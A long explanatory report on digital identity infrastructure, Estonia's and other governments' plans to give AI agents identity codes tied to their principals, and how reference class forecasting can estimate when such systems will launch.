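# How fast governments deploy digital trust infrastructure, and what that implies for AI agents

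## What digital trust infrastructure is and how its arrival is dated

Digital trust infrastructure is the set of shared systems, such as identity schemes, registers and certificate systems, that let one party check who or what another party is and what it may do. *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a guide for newcomers to Estonia's state data network, traces such record-keeping from clay tablets through parchment and paper to databases. The World Bank's *ID4D Practitioner's Guide* calls civil registries, population registers and national identity schemes "foundational ID systems" because they supply proof of legal identity for a whole population. Other registers cover things such as land, vehicles, companies and drones.

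AI agents now use online services. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, such as filing a form or buying a ticket. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Several governments plan an agent register, a state-run or state-required list that links agents, or the codes they use, to their principals. The question here is when states will run working systems that identify AI agents and tie them to their principals. Answering it requires some knowledge of what these systems do and a fixed rule for deciding when one has arrived.

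### How a person files a tax return online

Estonia is a good example because 99% of tax declarations there are filed online, according to e-Estonia's *e-Tax*. Kadri, an invented taxpayer, lives and works in Tallinn.

Kadri's entry in the Estonian Ministry of the Interior's population register contains her name, date of birth, residence, citizenship, family relations and an eleven-digit personal code. The first digit shows her sex and the next six her date of birth. Three more distinguish her from other children born that day, and the last is a check digit produced by a formula. The code is an identifier, which is a unique code that names someone or something. Identification means working out which entry a person corresponds to. People do this by face and voice, as Veldre remarks, but computers need a number to tell one Mr Smith from another.

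The code is not secret. It appears on invoices and class lists, and *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) compares it to an address rather than a lock. To sign in, Kadri therefore needs a credential that proves her right to use the code. Hers can be an ID-card with PIN codes, a mobile-ID on her phone's SIM card or the Smart-ID app. Authentication is the check on that credential, and it shows only that whoever signs in controls the credential and is the same subject as last time. According to a US government guide, *Mapping of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5 Identification and Authentication Controls*, a separate and earlier step, identity proofing, establishes that a specific physical person is behind an identity.

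Kadri signs in to the tax board's online environment through a central National Authentication Service, as the board explains in its guide *For foreigners*. The board is then the relying party, the bank, agency or website that accepts a credential as proof. A relying party typically does this to process a transaction or grant access to a system, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kadri's return already shows her wages if her employer declared them correctly. In 2026 she could file it from 16 February to 30 April, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *About submitting income tax returns to foreigners working in Estonia*, and the first refunds went out on 5 March.

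Estonian agencies hold their data in separate databases and request facts from one another over a data exchange layer called X-tee (X-Road in English). Estonia chose this design after a hacker assembled an illegal "superdatabase" of private records in 1996. X-tee encrypts each request and logs its time, the institution, the type of request and, where the owner of the data requires it, the personal code of the human who made it. Personal codes also let one query join records from several databases.

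The remaining part is authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated party may do. Kadri may file her own return and see her own payment history, but she may see her neighbour's only if the neighbour grants her the right. The board's *Requirements for authorisations* defines an authorisation as a set of rights within which a representative may act for a principal. If Kadri owns a company, her accountant signs in with the accountant's own credential and files under rights that the company granted. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Each is a machine-readable relation between two identifiers, with a scope and an end date. Other systems can query Pääsuke, a central mandate register, to find out which authorisations are currently valid.

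### The same return, filed by an AI agent

Now Kadri asks an AI agent to file the return. The agent has no credential of its own, so she either signs in and lets it take over the browser, or gives it her PIN. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board warns users on its sign-in page not to give their PINs to anyone. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the security specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes handing personal credentials to agents as a common pattern. Among organisations, only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, according to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The rest run them on shared keys or staff members' credentials.

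To the board, the visit looks like Kadri's, because the credential is genuine and every log entry carries her code. Ilves contrasts this with the accountant. When the accountant acts for a client, the systems involved record that she is not the client, what the client has allowed her to do, and when her authority ends. They have no such record for the agent.

Suppose the agent claims a deduction for kindergarten fees that Kadri never paid. The record shows that she claimed it. She has no evidence that software did, and the board has no good evidence that she meant to. The agent also has far more power than it needs to file the income tax return she asked for, because anyone signed in as Kadri can submit customs declarations or reschedule her tax arrears. Its access continues after the return is filed, since an agent that holds Kadri's PIN can use it until she changes it or the card expires,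 which may be five years away. In Finland, by contrast, a mandate for a human representative must have a start and an end date, at most 25 years apart, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Authorised intermediary*.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has the permissions its actions need.

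Kadri cannot enter the agent as her representative, as she would an accountant, because a mandate joins two identifiers and the agent has none. European law has no obvious place for an agent's identifier either, since the European Union's regulation on electronic identification limits the term to data that represent a natural or legal person, or a natural person who represents another. Estonia's plan for an agent code, which its prime minister announced in June 2026, is an attempt to give agents an identifier.

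Experts disagree about how much new technology this requires. The answer affects timing, since adding a code to a working identity system should be quicker than building a system from nothing. Fisher and Galluzzo think that existing methods can handle many cases, usually OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app access a user's calendar without the user's password. With an "on-behalf-of" extension, the token that the agent presents names the user and the agent separately. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that designers must start again from first principles, because people have a body that anchors their identity, whereas anyone with an agent's files can copy it without limit, and the same input can lead it to different actions.

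Yet Otsuka and colleagues also find that OAuth copes well when one user delegates to one client, as Kadri does. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) likewise judges current tools adequate within a single organisation's systems while the user is present. Problems arise when Kadri's agent passes part of the job to a second agent at another firm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that let each agent in such a chain narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing a chain back to the human who started it. So the extension approach looks sufficient for a resident's own agent at a state service, but not for chains of agents across firms and borders.

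Official work has so far started with the easier case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a NIST project that covers agents inside companies and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The project therefore does not yet cover an agent like Kadri's, which comes to a tax board from outside.

Registers also cannot guarantee how a party will behave, because authentication only establishes who is connected. An agent with a perfect register entry can still misread an invoice, but the entry identifies a principal who is accountable for the mistake.

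### Why "deployed" is ambiguous

Governments, suppliers and journalists mean different events when they call such a system "deployed". The word may refer to a legal duty, which can exist before any software does, or to the release of an app, which can happen before any bank or agency accepts it. It may also refer to a service that people use every week, which usually comes last.

The figures for digital identity vary greatly depending on what counts as its arrival. ID4Africa's 2016 guide *Digital Identity* reported that 75% of the world had adopted some form of electronic identity, 47% had deployed some kind of online service with it, and only 13% had deployed the full range.

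Even a single law can have several dates. Estonia's parliament passed the *Population Register Act* (2017) on 25 October 2017. Most of it came into force on 1 January 2019, and the rest a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), the act behind the European wallet, was adopted on 11 April 2024 and published on 30 April.

The arrival of digital trust infrastructure is hard to date partly because no single body builds all of it. The World Bank's *Roles and responsibilities* recommends splitting identity provision, authentication and authorisation between organisations so that none holds too much power. In Estonia the police issue the ID-cards, three phone operators supply mobile-ID, the State Information System Authority runs the centre of X-tee, and the tax board decides whom to admit. Each part can be ready in a different year, and Kadri can file only once all of them are.

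### The dates, and one programme measured by them

To compare programmes, we therefore need to date the same milestones in each. The table defines six milestones and applies them to an invented country that sets out to give its four million adults a digital identity.

| Date | Definition | Invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| Decision date | The government publicly commits itself to building the system | 1 March 2015 |
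| Promised date | The first official date given for launch | 1 March 2017 |
| Law | The legislature adopts the act on which the system rests | 1 September 2016 |
| Launch | The public can first obtain the credential and use it for a real service | 1 September 2019 |
| General use | Half of the intended people or things have enrolled | 1 March 2023 |
| Cancellation | The programme ends before launch, or closes after launch without reaching general use | None |

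The system launched fifteen months after the supplier signed its contract in June 2018, three years after the law, and four and a half years after the decision. General use came eight years after the decision. All of these durations are accurate, so the answer depends on which start and end points are used.

Measures of delay shift in the same way. The schedule ratio is the actual duration divided by the estimated one. Counted from the decision date, the government promised a launch in 24 months and took 54, a ratio of 2.25. Counted from the law, it promised six months and took 36, a ratio of 6. Suppose that in 2018 a new minister announced a new target of July 2019. The launch would be two months late against that target, and the ratio from the decision date would fall to 54 divided by 52, or 1.04. Because revising the target can make a late programme look punctual, and the choice of start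 date also changes the ratio, this report measures each programme from the decision date against its first official promise.

The decision date is the least certain of the six, because governments float ideas before they commit to them and do not always record when they committed. Veldre dates the start of X-tee to "around 1998", based on one participant's recollection. A pilot in 2000 connected three databases and was shown at a public conference, but it was not a launch by the definition above because residents could not yet use it. The start dates of older cases like this are uncertain by a year or so.

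General use also has a weakness, because enrolment is easy to inflate. In the invented country, two million adults had the credential by March 2023, but perhaps 600,000 of them had used it in the past year. Figures for active use, where they exist, belong beside the enrolment figure. For registers of drones, devices or companies, proof of registration replaces the credential, and the registered items replace the people.

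For AI agents, launch means the first day a member of the public can obtain a code or credential for an agent and use it at a real service, such as the tax board, which can then tell the agent from its principal and see what the agent is allowed to do. A law requiring companies to register their agents does not count, and neither does a pilot with invited firms. General use is harder to measure because nobody knows how many agents there are. One analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems, and Ilves relays the point that a person may run dozens of agents, in dozens of versions, in a single day. Most of those will stop running before anyone could enrol them. Principals are easier to count, so the workable threshold for general use is half of the people and organisations that have agents acting for them.

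## What governments plan for identifying AI agents, and by when

CPO Magazine judged in June 2026 that Estonia was closer than any other government to launching a system that identifies AI agents to public services. In November, the Estonian cabinet approved a bill to create a code for agents. China has published a standard, and US officials have planned pilots inside government. These are different kinds of project, although headlines call them all IDs for agents, and none is yet a service the public can use.

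| Plan | What exists | Date | Whose agents or systems it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: agent code | Bill with cabinet approval | 12 November 2026 | Agents acting for individual residents |
| Estonia: Reason Reserve | Study with one pilot service | May 2026 to April 2028 | Agencies that receive requests from agents |
| China: agent interconnection | Published national standard | 26 June 2026 | Firms that build and connect agents |
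| US: intelligence agencies' identity service | Planned pilots | Autumn 2026 | Agents inside government |
| US: NIST project on agent identity | Project outline | 2026 | Agents inside companies |

### Estonia's agent code

The plan came from Eesti.ai, a national AI programme that Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched with entrepreneurs on 27 January 2026. It aims to raise the value of human labour and grow the economy, according to the Estonian Government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026). On 17 June its advisory board proposed digital identities for AI agents. Michal backed the proposal and the government announced it the same day, so the decision date is 17 June 2026.

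In the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Michal argues that agents need digital identities because software will increasingly compile reports, prepare declarations and deal with information systems on people's behalf. Everyone involved must then know who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is responsible. The government wants people to be able to limit what each agent can do, for example to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or acting up to a fixed sum. A person could then let an agent fill in their tax return but keep the right to submit it.

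The word "identities" caused confusion. Bloomberg's headline described Estonia as granting legal rights to bots, and a former minister speculated in a national newspaper about the first official non-human member of society. Ilves, a former government chief information officer according to Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026), replied in August that nearly all the coverage had missed what Estonia was building. The reply was a personal view, not government policy, but it is the fullest public account of the design at that stage.

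In that design, a person asks the state for a second code, in the same format as their personal code but from a visibly different series. The working assumption was that these codes would begin with 9. The first digit of a human code shows the holder's sex, so a leading 9 would show that a machine was acting. The state would keep the codes in a separate register and tie each one to its owner. Mandates would attach to the code, just as an accountant's mandate attaches to the accountant's personal code.

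The code would therefore identify Kadri's software in general, not any one program. Ilves calls it a digital twin of the person but asks readers for a better term. Kadri could change agents every week and keep the code. In June, by contrast, DigiconAsia described a plan to give each agent a unique code.

Tying the code to the person avoids the copying problem that Otsuka and colleagues raised, because the identity no longer depends on the software. It may also fit the European definition of an identifier more easily. But the record would not show which agent acted. If Kadri runs three agents and one of them claims the false kindergarten deduction, the tax board would learn that a machine made the claim and that Kadri is responsible for it, but Kadri would have to work out which agent it was.

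### The October draft and its critics

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, turned the plan into a draft law. Vahtras had previously run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. By 19 October, practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised the draft, while the other ministries had not commented.

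Originally, both individuals and companies were to register agents, and each person could have several. Under the October draft, only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises reporting by the public broadcaster ERR.

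This should make a launch easier, because the state has fewer cases to handle. But in the first stage a company cannot register a bookkeeping agent to do its accountant's work, which was Ilves's main example and the one that best explains the idea. General use is also a smaller target for now, because it means half of the residents who have agents acting for them. If companies join later, a scheme that had passed that threshold could fall below it.

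In 11 pages of comments, Cybernetica, an IT company known for helping design Estonia's e-government, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. It warned that adopting the draft unchanged could be dangerous and advised the ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The code is only an identifier, so it cannot prove that the software presenting it is entitled to use it. For that, Ansper said, the agent needs strong authentication and a means of signing, both about as secure as an ID-card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If agents have weaker protection and users give them broad authority, the scheme could lower security overall.

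For example, suppose Kadri's agent signs in with a key stored in a cloud account, and she has given it every right she has at the tax board. A thief who previously needed her credential and her PIN to file in her name now needs only the password to the cloud account.

Even a weakly protected code with a narrow mandate would be an improvement for someone who has already given an agent their PIN, because that person has handed over full access. The danger Ansper describes is greatest for careful people, who would never share a PIN but might trust an official scheme. It also grows as the system allows broader mandates. Strictly limiting what an agent may do would answer part of the objection without any new credential.

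Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That answers the critics who saw a step towards legal personhood, but not Ansper, who was concerned about how a service can be sure that the machine using Kadri's code is really hers. Without a strong credential, an honest agent can use the code to declare itself, but a service cannot use it to detect an impostor.

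Vahtras's better argument is that people already use agents to analyse emails and to review bank balances and mobile phone plans. Agents also look for cheap flights, choose seats and pay, sometimes with credit card details the user has typed in. Vahtras thinks these habits show why the state has to regulate agents. They do show that waiting does harm, but not whether this draft would reduce it.

No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister who had announced the plan. The cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November, just under five months after the announcement. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. According to the same report, the plan is meant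 to show clearly whether a person or an agent acted, and to keep the agent's actions secure, under control and tied to a particular person.

*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported the next day that the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code. Amending an existing act is quicker than writing a new one. Parliament still had to vote on the bill, and that vote would determine when it became law but not the launch date.

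### The part that agencies have to build

A code is of no use to Kadri until the tax board knows what to do with it. The Estonian Information System Authority, which runs the centre of X-tee, has a separate project for this called Reason Reserve. The authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes how the work is divided. The agent code covers how a person grants authority to an agent, while Reason Reserve covers how an institution checks that authority, permits the right actions and records them.

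The authority distinguishes between an agent retrieving information from a public service, carrying out an action such as submitting an application, and needing a person's approval or signature. Permission to retrieve information should not imply permission to act, and permission to act does not settle who has to sign. For example, the agent could have the right to read Kadri's wage data but not to file her return. Even if it had the right to file, the board would have to decide whether she must confirm the return herself.

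Much of this can build on existing systems. The authority plans to examine how far X-tee, the national electronic identity, and Pääsuke (the central mandate register) meet the need. It will then write guidance and extra requirements, and test one complete process in a selected service. The planned safeguards include permissions that users can withdraw at any time, which would address the problem of an agent keeping Kadri's PIN for years.

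The work runs from May 2026 to April 2028 on a budget of €1 million. The authority has left the detailed architecture open until it has done its analysis and testing. As of 21 October 2026 it had not set a date for consulting suppliers.

April 2028, 22 months after the decision date, is the closest thing Estonia has to an official timetable. The authority has committed to a pilot by then, which may be closed to the public, but has not promised a launch by then. The tax board could move sooner, because it runs its own detailed permissions system and need not wait for common rules. It could also move later if the pilot reveals problems that need another law.

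Michal gave no launch date in June, and DigiconAsia noted at the time that the government had announced no firm timeline. A schedule ratio requires a promised date, so the only guide for the forecast is how long comparable systems took from decision to launch. If the government now names a date, it will be the first official promise, and any delay will count from then.

### China and the United States

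On 26 June 2026, nine days after Estonia's announcement, China's State Administration for Market Regulation released the country's first national standard on how AI agents connect with one another. Cao (2026), drawing on the state broadcaster CCTV, reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that its seven parts range from the overall architecture to identity codes and the use of tools. The regulator wants a single framework for managing the identities of all agents.

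Estonia's plan starts with a resident who wants help with a form, while China's starts with firms whose agents must deal securely with agents elsewhere. China has therefore taken on the harder case, because Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for chains of agents across firms. China also hopes that standard components will cut development costs and bring products to market sooner.

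A standard can define what an identity code looks like, but somebody still has to issue the codes, keep the register and persuade banks and agencies to check them. China had gone further than Estonia on paper, since its regulator had published a standard while Estonia had a bill. But neither had launched a code that an ordinary person could use at a real service.

In the United States, the most direct call for agent IDs came from Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the intelligence community. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported his remarks on 12 August. Cossa sees a conflict between independent agents and "zero trust", the security principle that a system should trust no user or device by default and should grant as little access as possible. The two conflict because an agent that works independently needs access to everything its task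 requires. Cossa argued that the only way to reconcile them is to start with a common identity system, which he said the government did not yet have across its agencies.

Cossa's office has paid for a shared identity management service and planned to begin testing tools in working environments in the autumn of 2026. This claim is firmer than most because the date is near and Cossa has a budget. But it concerns the government's own systems, where the same authority can issue the credential and decide which services must accept it. NIST's project on agent identity also begins with agents inside organisations. Neither would give an American taxpayer's agent a code to show to the tax authority.

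CPO Magazine mentions, for comparison, an Argentine draft on companies made up of AI agents. The draft concerns what kind of company the law should recognise, not how websites identify agents.

### Who expects agent IDs soon, and what they stand to gain

Michal made the boldest claim, that Estonia will be the first country with official digital identities for agents if it acts "quickly, and smartly". The claim is only about being first, so Estonia could fulfil it in 2027 or in 2031 as long as no other country got there earlier. News reports tended to leave out the condition that Estonia act quickly and smartly. For example, Desmarais wrote in *Estonia creates AI ‘ID Codes’ to govern autonomous agents* that the government will launch the codes. Desmarais also cited research finding that methods such as multi-factor login cannot govern agents that act at machine speed.

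Ilves offers the best reason to expect a quick result. Estonia already has a common set of codes and a way to record who may act for whom, and most of the several billion queries that cross X-tee each year already pass between machines, so Ilves sees the agent code as a modest extension. The argument is convincing for the code and the mandates, which would add new entries to existing kinds of record. It is weaker for the credential, because Estonians prove their identity with a card, SIM card or phone that they hold, and an agent on a distant server has none of these. Cybernetica's criticism concerns the credential, so the remaining work may be larger than Ilves suggests.

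Other advocates argue that a system is needed soon, but their arguments give little indication of how long one takes to build. In a TechRadar article published on 4 September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras discussed what a registration framework could look like and urged readers to close a gap in accountability before businesses rely on agents (Vahtras, 2026). Six weeks later the minister was pressing to speed up the law. CPO Magazine describes the plan as a natural result of Eesti.ai, which had already put agents with sensitive permissions into government customer service and schools.

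Many of the plan's advocates would benefit from it. Eesti.ai, whose board proposed the code, is a joint effort with entrepreneurs who want wider use of AI. Vahtras is the minister responsible. Philipp Pointner, who praised the plan as a precedent in Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*, is chief of digital identity at Jumio, a biometrics firm that could gain customers if agents need verified owners. Cossa's office had begun to fund the kind of system Cossa was asking for.

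The critics also have interests. Cybernetica helped design the existing state systems and might win work from a more demanding scheme. But its objection can be tested by checking whether the final law requires a credential as strong as an ID-card. The company argued about safety rather than timing, but meeting its demand would take time. The state would have to choose and build a method for agents to authenticate and sign before the first resident could safely use a code.

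## How to forecast a project from similar past projects

Estonia has not named a launch date for its agent code, so a forecast has to start from other evidence. Reference class forecasting predicts a project's cost or duration from the spread of outcomes among similar past projects, called its reference class. The forecaster sets aside most of what makes the new project distinctive and looks up how often projects in that class finish, and how late.

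### The inside view and the outside view

The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favourite example. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had all taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly weaker than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

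The expert first forecast from the inside view, using the project's own tasks, people and obstacles, and then from the outside view, using what happened to other projects. The expert already knew their discouraging record but did not use it until a colleague asked.

Experiments are consistent with this anecdote. In one study, college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, that group's average prediction was 20% lower.

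Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who turned the idea into a routine for public works, names two causes of low estimates. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to judge the future more favourably than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is when planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval or funding. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) cites interviews by Martin Wachs, in which one planner described repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and cutting cost figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. A better forecast is useful to planners who are honestly optimistic, but not to those who misstate the figures on purpose.

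### Reading off an uplift

The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and its treatment of roads is a good example of the steps.

The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new project. The department's road class held 172 completed projects, including motorways, local roads and bus lanes.

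Next, the forecaster builds the distribution of outcomes by calculating each road's cost overrun and sorting the overruns from smallest to largest. The overrun is the actual cost divided by the cost estimated at the decision to build, with inflation removed, minus one. It was 10% or less for 40% of the roads, 15% or less for half, 32% or less for 80%, and 45% or less for 90%.

The forecaster then places the new project in that distribution, assuming by default that it has the same chances as the other projects. Flyvbjerg allows managers to assume a better position only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did.

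The last step is to read off the uplift, the percentage added to an estimate for a chosen chance of staying within it. A sponsor who wants an 80% chance of building a £100 million motorway within budget adds 32% and sets aside £132 million. A sponsor content with an even chance adds 15%. Rail projects need more: 40% for an even chance, 57% for an 80% chance and 68% for a 90% chance. (Flyvbjerg's example of a £300 million metro gives £504 million as the 80% budget, but that is the 90% figure. The 57% uplift makes it £471 million.)

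A city building one metro cannot offset an overrun with savings elsewhere, so it should choose a high level of certainty. A ministry with hundreds of projects can accept more risk on each. For portfolios like this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the mean overrun, which is higher than the median because extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve predicts (a "fat tail").

The engineering firm Ove Arup first applied these uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed plans for Edinburgh's second tram line for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance, so the promoter's total had less than an even chance of being enough.

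The same arithmetic works for dates. The invented digital identity programme had a schedule ratio of 2.25, so it overran by 125%, and a class of such programmes would give an uplift in months. Where a government has given no date, as in Estonia, the forecaster uses how long the past projects took, as the curriculum expert did.

### How well it has worked

The best-known test of forecasting from similar past projects is Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021), which studied 107 transport projects, each costing more than $100 million. Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003, and Park reports that the mean cost overrun there fell from 38% to 5%.

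The 5% in that comparison comes from only 39 of the 107 projects, the British ones. The other 68 were American and served as a second comparison. The 38% comes from an earlier review of 50 large British public projects, which the consultancy Mott MacDonald carried out for the Treasury.

The mix of projects also changed. Mott MacDonald's review covered buildings and IT as well as transport, whereas 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads. Roads in Flyvbjerg's older data overran by only 20% on average, so the shift towards roads might account for about half of the fall. Park also counts contingency as part of the estimate, which lowers the measured overrun even when the final cost is the same. A road that costs £125 million is 25% over a budget of £100 million but only 9% over a budget of £115 million that includes contingency.

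A fairer test is whether projects stay within budget as often as planners intended. British planners set budgets to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of projects stayed within them. That is 24 projects when we would expect 19 or 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. American planners, who used computer simulations of project risks, aimed for 70%, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70% level, the British projects came in 5% under budget on average and the American ones 8% over. The difference was statistically significant across all projects (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09).

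The American comparison is therefore the better evidence, and it modestly favours the method. Two limits matter for agent registers. Park included only completed projects, so the worst failures are missing. Also, the UK Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, so the study has no evidence about dates.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies from Cranfield University and found that the method generally worked well, with exceptions. Among 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate cost forecasts before design, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. That result is encouraging for Estonia's code, which is still at an early stage. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent reason to switch to the method, because existing forecasts were already good. A long study of one Danish megaproject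 found no improvement.

Most of this evidence comes from construction. A reviewed 2017 paper found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. The case for using the method on digital systems therefore rests more on the general argument for the outside view than on direct tests.

### What the critics dispute

Several objections in the Cranfield review concern how funders and sponsors respond to budget uplifts. A funder may refuse the uplift, since few parliaments will raise a budget from $1 billion to $1.68 billion after the estimate is done. A compromise of 20% may be too small to prevent an overrun but large enough to encourage extra spending. Sponsors can also game the correction by lowering their estimates. A sponsor who wants a final budget of £100 million and expects a 32% uplift can submit £76 million.

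Flyvbjerg recommends combining the method with tight contracts, independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues also recommend that one team make the estimate and another adjust it. Kahneman told Park that the method can correct deliberate distortion as well as honest optimism, if independent agencies do the check. An outside forecast of Estonia's launch avoids most of these problems because it doesn't use the sponsor's estimate or give the sponsor money to spend.

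The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called the findings of Flyvbjerg and colleagues "fake news". Among other objections, they argued that overruns should be measured from the budget at contract signing, because starting from the decision to build inflates them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors, but the decision to build is the right one for judging whether politicians were well informed. That reply is convincing, and it also supports timing the deployment of agent registers from the date of the decision to build them.

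The critics also accused Flyvbjerg's team of cherry-picking from an unrepresentative sample. The team conceded that its original 258 projects were probably unrepresentative but argued that the true record is worse, because managers of bad projects have reasons to withhold data. It denied cherry-picking, saying its rule was to include every project with valid and reliable data. But the team judged which data were valid, and confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing much of the material, so outsiders cannot fully check its decisions.

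The main dispute is over what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that if the errors were honest, projects would cost less than planned about as often as they cost more, but 86% of the projects they studied cost more. They argue that planners know scope tends to grow and still underestimate it.

That lopsided record rules out simple random error among approved projects, but it does not show that planners are biased. If estimates are honest and err equally in both directions, but governments approve the projects that look cheapest, the approved list will contain mostly underestimates. A forecaster can use the record without knowing its cause, as long as governments keep choosing and managing projects in much the same way.

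The two sides also disagreed about Edinburgh, where the trams cost more than the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that a budget with an 80% chance of holding will be exceeded one time in five, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a single project is very weak evidence for or against the method.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for the psychological explanation rests on methodological artefacts. Cantarelli, who co-signed Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply, now writes with Cranfield colleagues that the science is "far from settled".

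### Cancelled and unfinished projects

Kahneman's expert said that 40% of teams never finished and that the others took seven to ten years. A forecast needs both the share of projects that never finish and the time the others take, but Park's data cover only the time. Some digital identity programmes are cancelled and others are still under way, so the forecaster has to combine completed, cancelled and ongoing programmes.

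This example uses ten invented programmes, each timed from its decision date, to estimate the chance that a similar programme launches by year 8. Four launched, in years 3, 5, 5 and 8. Governments cancelled two, in years 4 and 6. The other four were unfinished when last checked, in years 2, 7, 9 and 10.

Simple counts give poor estimates. All four programmes that launched did so by year 8, which suggests 100%. Four of the six programmes with a known outcome launched, which gives 67%. Four of all ten launched, which gives 40%, but that figure counts the programme last seen in year 2 as a failure when it had hardly begun.

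A better method takes each year in order and multiplies the chance that a programme is still under way by the share of those under way that launch that year. An unfinished programme counts only until it was last observed.

| Year | Programmes in view | What happened | Chance of still being under way | Chance of launch in this year | Total chance of launch so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | One last seen, unfinished | 100% | 0 | 0 |
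| 3 | 9 | One launch | 100% | 1/9 = 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 8 | One cancellation | 8/9 = 88.9% | 0 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 7 | Two launches | 7/9 = 77.8% | 7/9 × 2/7 = 22.2% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 5 | One cancellation | 5/9 = 55.6% | 0 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 4 | One last seen, unfinished | 4/9 = 44.4% | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 3 | One launch | 4/9 = 44.4% | 4/9 × 1/3 = 14.8% | 48.1% |

The programme has a 48% chance of launching by year 8. By the same method, it has a 22% chance of being cancelled by then, which leaves a 30% chance that it is still going but has not launched. The calculation treats cancellation as a competing outcome because a cancelled programme can no longer launch.

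A common shortcut treats the two cancelled programmes as if the observer had lost track of them, so only launches reduce the estimated share that has not launched. That share falls to 8/9 in year 3, 8/9 × 5/7 in year 5, and 8/9 × 5/7 × 2/3, or 42%, in year 8. This gives a 58% chance of launch by year 8.

The shortcut is ten points higher because it assumes that the cancelled programmes would have launched at the same rate as the others. It estimates how fast programmes would launch if governments never cancelled them. The 48% is the relevant figure for forecasting whether a working system will exist by a given year.

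A forecaster can also use the table to update an estimate as a programme ages. Suppose a programme has survived year 5 without launching or being abandoned. At the start, its chance of getting that far was 5/9, and its chance of launching in the following three years was 4/27. Its chance of launching by year 8 is now 4/27 divided by 5/9, or 27%. The expert in Kahneman's story had to recall teams at the same stage because the odds of finishing depend on how far a project has got.

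Both calculations assume that programmes no longer observed resemble those of the same age that still are. This is reasonable if the observer stopped collecting data on a certain day, but doubtful if news of a programme stopped because the programme was in trouble. With only ten cases, one delay can also change the result considerably. If the year-8 launch had slipped to year 9, the estimated chance of launch by year 8 would have dropped from 48% to 33%.

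### Hand-picked cases

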